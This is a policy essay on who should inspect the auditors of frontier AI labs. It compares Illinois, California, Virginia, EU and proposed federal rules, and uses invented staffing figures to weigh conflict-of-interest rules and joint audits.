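The PCAOB does not inspect the work behind SOC 2 reports. State boards license the accountants, and a firm that issues the reports must undergo peer review every three years by a reviewer it chooses from a qualified list. Andersen passed peer review under much the same arrangement. Companies usually show their SOC 2 reports only to customers who promise confidentiality, so outsiders cannot compare one auditor's record with another's.

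Many companies that sell software for collecting SOC 2 evidence also introduce their customers to auditors. An auditor who gets most of her clients this way may depend more on the software company than on any one client. An ordinary test of fee dependence would not detect this, because the software company is not the client.

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused one such company, Delve, of misleading its customers about whether they met the standards. The writer alleged that Delve supplied made-up evidence and drafted auditors' conclusions before the auditors had reviewed anything. Delve denied this and said that it provides software and templates, that independent licensed auditors issue the reports, and that customers may bring their own auditor.

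An anonymous accusation is weak evidence, and Delve's account of its role could be accurate. But a customer holding one of these reports had no good way to find out who was right, because no inspector had been reviewing the audit files. After a similar accusation against a firm that audits public companies, the PCAOB could review some of the firm's audits. A board that is given a SOC 2 report as proof of a lab's access controls should ask for a Type 2 report whose boundary includes every place the lab stores the model, and ask who introduced the auditor.

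### Who would check an AI auditor

None of the AI rules adopted so far provides for routine inspection of finished audits. The table compares those rules with the main proposals. Several entries are judgements because the details do not exist yet.

| Arrangement | Who would check the auditor | How the overseer could be captured |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Nobody in particular | There is no overseer to capture |
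| California laws | A state agency, after a complaint; for accountants, their licensing board | Labs help to shape the criteria; accountants answer to their own profession's board |
| Virginia law | Undecided | Depends on the agency |
| EU code of practice | The European AI Office, indirectly | It takes advice from evaluators it may need to criticize |
| Industry standards body | The body's own examiners | Labs would pay for it and could help to run it |
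| Accreditation | An accreditation body | Assessors pay its fees |
| Federal law | Probably CAISI or a new agency | Politicians can replace its leaders; staff may want jobs at labs |

The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised state lawmakers on this subject, describes the three states' laws in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. Only the Illinois law requires a lab to hire an auditor.

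### Illinois

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest developers to pay an outsider to audit their compliance with the Act every year. They must have a safety framework that covers protecting unreleased model weights from people inside and outside the company, and managing the risks of internal use. An audit under the Act should therefore cover the access-control claim, which the White House accord does not clearly cover. The lead auditor must sign the results, and the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days.

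The Act's independence rules bar a lab from making payment depend on the audit's results, and bar the lab and the auditor from having a "financial interest" in each other. The Act does not define that phrase, so it is unclear whether Accenture's business of installing Anthropic's models would count.

The Act gives nobody the job of enforcing those standards on the auditor. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that it creates no licence, registry or disciplinary board. They run an AI assurance company and would benefit from a recognized profession, but the Act's text supports them on this point. They overstate its restrictions when they suggest that it forbids auditors to have research relationships with labs, since it mentions only financial interests.

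The Illinois Act fines labs but not their auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's Attorney General can seek them. The Act covers companies with revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A lab that hires a careless auditor has arguably complied with the Act.

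### California and Virginia

California has gone further towards regulating auditors but does not require labs to hire them. Its registration law (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) sets up a public registry by 2029. After that, auditors must register before carrying out certain audits of AI systems. The law covers audits of controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so an audit done only to satisfy the White House accord might fall outside it.

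Registered auditors may not judge their own work or discuss employment with the client during the audit. They must keep their evidence for ten years and may not punish staff who report them to the state. An earlier version of these rules would also have barred them from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit, but legislators dropped that ban.

The state agency may investigate after someone reports misconduct, and can remove an auditor from the registry after giving her a chance to correct the problem. Relying on complaints works poorly for access controls, because if an auditor overlooks the administrator account, most of the people who know about it would not want it found. Protection for the auditor's own staff helps, because someone in Carl Bass's position at Andersen could have gone to the state. But if the auditor is an accountant, the agency passes the case to the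 accountancy board, which may know little about AI.

The second Californian law, SB 813, creates a kind of approved list. By 2028 the same agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It needs the engineers' knowledge, but their employers will choose among the organisations that qualify.

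Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier version in which a state commission would have written minimum and advanced standards for AI audits. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and clarified that developers don't have to undergo audits. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed both changes. The bill's sponsor calls the result voluntary and flexible in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The history of peer review suggests a problem with a voluntary system, because when auditors of public companies no longer needed peer review, the firms with the worst reviews were the most likely to leave.

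Virginia has only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) asked for a report by 1 November on whether a framework for verification organisations is feasible and, if the commission recommends one, whether the state could license them. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as supporters hope.

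### The European code

In July 2025, the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing the code with American state bills, treats the code's reports on each model as the best basis for a single programme that would satisfy several governments. These reports include outside evaluations and security reviews.

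A company that signs agrees to have qualified outsiders evaluate its riskiest models. It can do without them if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the company searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators there are, but it gives companies little reason to help increase their number.

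The European AI Office can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, which would check the first evaluator's work. But its powers are over the company, so poor work would mainly hurt an evaluator's reputation. METR advises the AI Office on loss-of-control risk, so the office might find it awkward to announce that METR had missed something.

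### A FINRA for AI, accreditation and federal law

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines their compliance and fines violators. Brokers fund it through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. A similar body for AI could pay its staff more than a government agency can, which matters because engineers are so expensive to hire.

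FINRA's record also includes a failure to detect the largest known Ponzi scheme, run by Bernard Madoff. Examiners visited his brokerage many times, and a committee of FINRA's board concluded in 2009 that they had missed chances to uncover the fraud. Madoff had earlier chaired the Nasdaq stock market, which FINRA's predecessor owned, and his standing in the industry may have made examiners less suspicious. But he ran the fraud through an advisory business over which FINRA had no authority, so the failure was at least as much about the limits of FINRA's authority. An AI standards body with authority only over publicly released models would have a similar gap.

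FINRA's members are the brokers, so the members of a similar body for AI would be the labs. If that body inspected the labs' auditors, a tough inspection could embarrass the members who pay for it. A separate inspectorate, or a board on which labs have no votes, would reduce that problem.

Desai, whose firm sells accredited AI assurance, wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent review of the quality of their work. Accreditation bodies already do something like this for laboratories and certifiers by examining their methods and watching some of their work. But assessors pay for accreditation and could look for the least demanding accreditor. European law addresses this by allowing only one national accreditation body per country and forbidding those bodies to compete. An American scheme for AI would need a similar rule. It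 would also need inspectors to re-examine individual audits, because a firm can have excellent written methods and fail to follow them.

Federal law could supply the missing powers. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation that would require outside testing and embedded evaluators. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, already has a section on audits by independent verification organisations and another on CAISI, the government's AI testing centre.

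Making audits compulsory would not settle who inspects the auditors. CAISI is the obvious candidate because its staff understand the models, but it also tests models itself, so it could end up inspecting auditors whose conclusions differ from its own. To help an inspectorate last, legislators could fund it through a levy, give its leaders fixed terms, and require it to publish its results every year, which would at least make any sudden leniency visible. They could also leave states free to run their own inspections.

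### Inspection by contract

A board whose auditor starts this month can arrange a private version of inspection. The contract can require the auditor to keep her evidence for ten years, as California will require, and let a reviewer chosen by the independent board committee reopen part of the work each year. The auditor should not know in advance which part. The reviewer might repeat the comparison of all 3,000 permissions with the list, or search one cluster for copies of the model. If several labs' committees hired the same reviewer, the committees could also compare their auditors.

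The consequences of a bad review can be modest. The auditor might have to redo the work for free, and the committee could publish the reviewer's verdict. Part of her fee could depend on how well her findings match the reviewer's, as in the Gujarat experiment. A lawyer should check the wording of that fee term before 2028, because Illinois will forbid labs from tying an auditor's pay to the results of her audit. Pay that depends on accuracy ought to be lawful if the auditor earns the same for an accurate bad report as for an accurate clean one.

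## Combining the safeguards in a worked comparison

Some safeguards require additional people with much the same skills as the original auditor: an inspector to reopen an access-control audit, an outside reviewer to rate the faults, and a substitute to step in when a team member starts job talks with the lab. Other safeguards, such as cooling-off periods, make qualified people ineligible. Adopting every safeguard at full strength may therefore leave a board with too few people to do the audit.

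### How many people the rules leave

Suppose that 120 people are qualified to work on these audits, which is close to the combined technical staff of METR and the UK AI Security Institute. All the figures in this example are invented. A ban on financial ties excludes 25% of the 120, and a ban on close family ties excludes 10%. A cooling-off rule excludes 15% if it lasts one year and 30% if it lasts two. If the exclusions are unrelated, so that having one tie makes a person no more likely to have another, the number left is

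120 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 69 under the one-year rule

120 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 57 under the two-year rule

Auditing six companies with a team of ten at each takes 60 people, so the second year of cooling-off turns a small surplus into a small shortage. Ten is a reasonable team size, since Stein and colleagues assume that some model and security audits would take up to a dozen people for a single threat.

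More people remain if the ties fall on the same people.

| How the ties fall | Left under the one-year rule | Left under the two-year rule |
|---|---|---|
| On different people | 60 | 42 |
| Unrelated | 69 | 57 |
| On the same people, as far as possible | 90 | 84 |

The ties probably overlap. An engineer who left a lab last spring is more likely than most people to own its shares, and may well have married a colleague. If the bottom row is close to the truth, the second year of cooling-off rules out only six people, and the case against it is weak. Evaluators could easily measure the overlap by having all their staff fill in the same form.

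Sixty people are only enough for the audit teams, though. If each lab also has an outside reviewer to rate the faults, and three inspectors reopen finished audits, the six labs need 69 people. With unrelated ties, the one-year rule leaves exactly 69, so nobody would be free to replace an evaluator who fell ill.

The supply of auditors with the rarest skills runs out first. Suppose 15 of the 120 are cluster specialists. Most of them learned the work at a lab, so a one-year rule excludes 40% of them and a two-year rule 60%. After the bans on financial and family ties, about six remain under the one-year rule, or one per lab. About four remain under the two-year rule, which leaves two labs without a specialist. Their auditors may never notice a spare copy of the model, even if they are fully independent.

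A board or legislator can enlarge the pool without giving up much protection by making it easier for people to sell their shares. If half of those with financial ties sold, the pool would grow from 69 to 80 people under the one-year rule and from 57 to 66 under the two-year rule. The second year of cooling-off removes 12 people, and these sales could offset about three-quarters of that loss.

Excluding people only from audits of labs they have ties to would also help. The one-year version of the rules excludes 51 of the 120 people. If half of those 51 have ties to only one lab, about 25 of them could still audit the other five.

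### When conflicts leave a company with one auditor

Large companies have faced a similar shortage of accounting firms since Andersen closed. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed them for *Public Accounting Firms* (2003). Of the companies that had answered by July 2003, 94% thought they would have three or fewer alternatives if they changed auditors.

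Most large companies thought that only the Big Four could audit them. Conflicts of interest, the new independence rules and the need for industry expertise left many with fewer than three alternatives to their current auditor. GAO describes a hypothetical oil company that uses one of the four as its auditor and another for its internal audits. A third firm does not bid because it serves only small oil companies. That leaves one candidate to replace the auditor, and it would very probably know that it had no competitor. The example was realistic about specialization, since the two leading firms in petroleum and coal products audited 95% of the industry's assets in 2002, up from 62% in 1997.

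Companies had created many of the conflicts themselves. GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) found that 96% of large companies bought some non-audit services from one of the four largest firms. A few kept an eligible auditor in reserve by never buying prohibited services from at least one of the four. A lab's board could do the same by naming two capable firms from which the lab may buy only audits. Accenture would be a poor choice for Anthropic or OpenAI because it already has partnerships with both.

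The limited choice of auditors seems to have done little harm in accounting. GAO found no significant effect on fees or quality, and only 9% of the large companies that had kept their auditor since 2003 called the independence rules a very important reason for doing so. But each of the four firms had tens of thousands of employees and could usually replace an accountant who had a conflict of interest, which an evaluator with 27 technical staff often cannot do.

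### Three candidates for the access-control audit

Suppose the board in the running example is considering a nonprofit evaluator that depends on donations, a large consulting firm that also sells AI services, and a government institute. The table describes each type in general terms, based mainly on METR, Accenture and the UK AI Security Institute.

| | Donor-funded nonprofit | Consulting firm | Government institute |
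|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | No fee from the lab; some donors may have invested in labs | The lab pays, but supplies a tiny share of the firm's revenue | Taxpayers |
| Other ties | Free use of models; friendships with lab staff | Sells the lab's models to its own customers | The government may want the lab's models |
| Skill | Strong on models, weaker on permissions and clusters | Strong on permissions, weaker on clusters and unreleased models | Strong on models and cyberattacks |
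| Staff moves | Hires from labs and may lose staff to them | Staff may hope for jobs with clients | Hires from labs, which pay far more |
| Right to publish | Free to give conclusions; the lab can redact evidence | Depends on the contract; the lab may have to approve reports at first | Depends on the access agreement and secrecy law |
| Outside oversight | Almost none | Little for this kind of work | Legislature, but no routine inspection of its audits |
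| Safeguard it needs most | Borrowed specialists | Someone else to rate the faults | A legal duty to publish its conclusions |

The nonprofit is probably the most likely of the three to report the forgotten administrator account, but it may not find the account. METR's terms for its team inside Anthropic are fairly good. Сизов reports that Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. For this audit, the nonprofit most needs a permissions specialist and a cluster specialist, both working under its direction.

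The consulting firm is more likely to find the account, but only if staff access is in scope. Anthropic describes Accenture's evaluation work as testing models, their alignment and their safeguards, so a board would have to add staff access. The firm also has more to lose by reporting a serious fault. Besides the business already described, Anthropic and Accenture are investing together in a centre inside Accenture that designs new products around Claude. A firm is unlikely to give up business like this for one audit, so a more realistic safeguard is to have a reviewer with no ties to the lab rate every fault the firm finds.

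A lab cannot dismiss a government institute, and the institute's staff may already have the security clearances they need. But the board cannot simply hire the institute, which decides what work to take on and may not be free for months. The government may also have its own reasons to treat the lab leniently. A duty on the institute to publish its conclusions, which no minister could waive, would reduce that risk.

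The nonprofit with borrowed specialists looks like the best choice for an audit that starts this month. It can greatly improve its chance of finding the account by bringing in two people, while the consulting firm would have to give up a line of business to be as trustworthy. A security firm that sells nothing else to any lab might be better still if it could borrow a cluster specialist.

### Pairing two auditors

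The board could also appoint two auditors with different weaknesses. In another invented example, the nonprofit without borrowed specialists has a 0.5 probability of finding a given fault and a 0.9 probability of reporting a fault it has found, so its audit quality is 0.45. For the consulting firm, these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, so its audit quality is 0.42.

If both search independently and write separate reports, the board hears of the fault with probability 1 − 0.55 × 0.58, or 0.68. Sharing their findings raises this further. At least one of them finds the fault with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. Once both know about it, at least one reports it with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96. The board therefore hears of the fault with probability 0.85 × 0.96 = 0.82, slightly better than the 0.76 for the single auditor who was both skilled and independent.

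The gain is smaller if the firm and the nonprofit have similar weaknesses. If the nonprofit finds only faults that the firm also finds, the result falls from 0.82 to 0.67. Two nonprofits might also be less independent of each other than they look. Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was earlier a founding adviser to Transluce.

Appointing several auditors does not help much if each studies something different. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. But their assignments are mostly separate, so one is unlikely to catch what another misses.

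France has required listed companies to have two auditors since 1966. The two firms divide the work, review each other's part and sign a joint report, which must disclose any disagreement over the opinion. *Joint Audit in France* (2022), a defence of the system by H3C, then the French audit regulator, credits having two auditors with uncovering problems at the media company Vivendi Universal and the perfume chain Marionnaud.

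Broader evidence is less favourable. *Joint Audit*, a review of the research, found limited support for the idea that two auditors do better work, and some evidence that they cost more. *Mandatory joint audit and audit quality*, a study of large European companies, found that those in France may even be more likely to narrowly beat an earnings target, a warning sign that profits have been adjusted.

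H3C cites estimates that a second auditor adds 10% to 30% to the cost of an audit. *Joint audits*, published by The CFO, describes a comparison which found that French companies paid 35% more for audits than British ones and 61% more than Italian ones, after adjusting for differences between the companies and their audits. Other national differences may explain part of those gaps.

For AI audits, the number of extra staff a second auditor requires matters more than the extra expense. If it requires 10% more staff, six teams of ten grow to 66 people in total, which is within the 69 available under the one-year rule. At 30%, the total is 78, which is too many. French auditors limit the extra work by dividing the audit between two firms, but then only one firm searches each area in full. Having two full teams search everything at six labs would take 120 people, which is the whole pool before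 any exclusions.

Denmark's experience shows that a second auditor can become a formality. Danish rules never set a minimum share of the work for each firm. H3C's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark* describes the "lunch auditor", who attended a few meetings, read the plan and a summary, and signed the report. Denmark made the second auditor optional in 2005, and 98% of listed companies had only one by 2019. French guidance presumes that the work is balanced if neither firm does more than 60% of it, and unbalanced if one does more than 70%. A board that appoints two AI auditors should likewise specify what each must do.

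An arrangement that needs fewer people would duplicate only the search for hidden routes to the model, where a missed fault could do the most harm. One team of six could spend two months a year at each of the six labs and repeat that search without seeing the main auditor's results. If those six people also replaced the six outside reviewers who rate faults, the total would stay at 69. They would be somewhat less detached than reviewers who never enter the building, but they would have much less contact with each lab than the main team has. They would also see secrets from all six labs, so they would need very good security.

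Pairing could also increase the supply of auditors. H3C argues that joint audits let smaller French firms build expertise in specialized markets, although the five largest networks still earned 88% of the fees from listed companies and similar clients in 2018. A security firm that worked alongside METR at one lab might be able to lead an audit at another a year or two later.

### What to adopt first

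A board should start with the safeguards that use few or no scarce people. It can require these this month:

- Independent directors approve the auditor, and only they can dismiss her. If the new board committee does not exist yet, the existing independent directors can do this.
- The contract covers access controls and sends the full report to those directors.
- Everyone on the audit team discloses shares, family ties, past work for labs and any job talks.
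- A one-year cooling-off rule applies to the lab under audit. People it excludes may search for faults but not rate them.
- A reviewer with no ties to the lab rates the faults.
- The lab buys nothing else from two firms that could take over the audit.

The first two matter most, because the other measures may achieve little if executives can dismiss the auditor or keep her report from the directors. The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum suggests two more terms, a time limit on redactions and protection for the auditor against retaliatory lawsuits, which need only a few words in the contract.

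Other safeguards need several labs to cooperate and could follow during 2027. Stein and colleagues suggest assigning auditors by expertise from a pool funded by both government and industry. A shared fund could pay fixed fees and employ the second team of six. A shared standard could provide one disclosure form for every evaluator, written rules on what evidence is sufficient, and an accreditation test. Two boards could start small by hiring the same reviewer and comparing their auditors' work. Random assignment should wait until the pool has several firms that pass the test.

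Only legislators can force labs to admit auditors they did not choose, make unwilling labs pay a levy, or empower inspectors to demand files and impose penalties. A law could also let people who join accredited auditors defer the tax on selling their shares, make a ban on auditors later working for the lab enforceable in California, and require government institutes to publish their conclusions.

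Legislators should be slower to impose a two-year cooling-off period. If ties are unrelated, filling all 69 posts under that rule would take about 146 qualified people, 26 more than in the example. A law could set the period at one year and let the overseer extend it to two once a yearly count shows that enough people are available.
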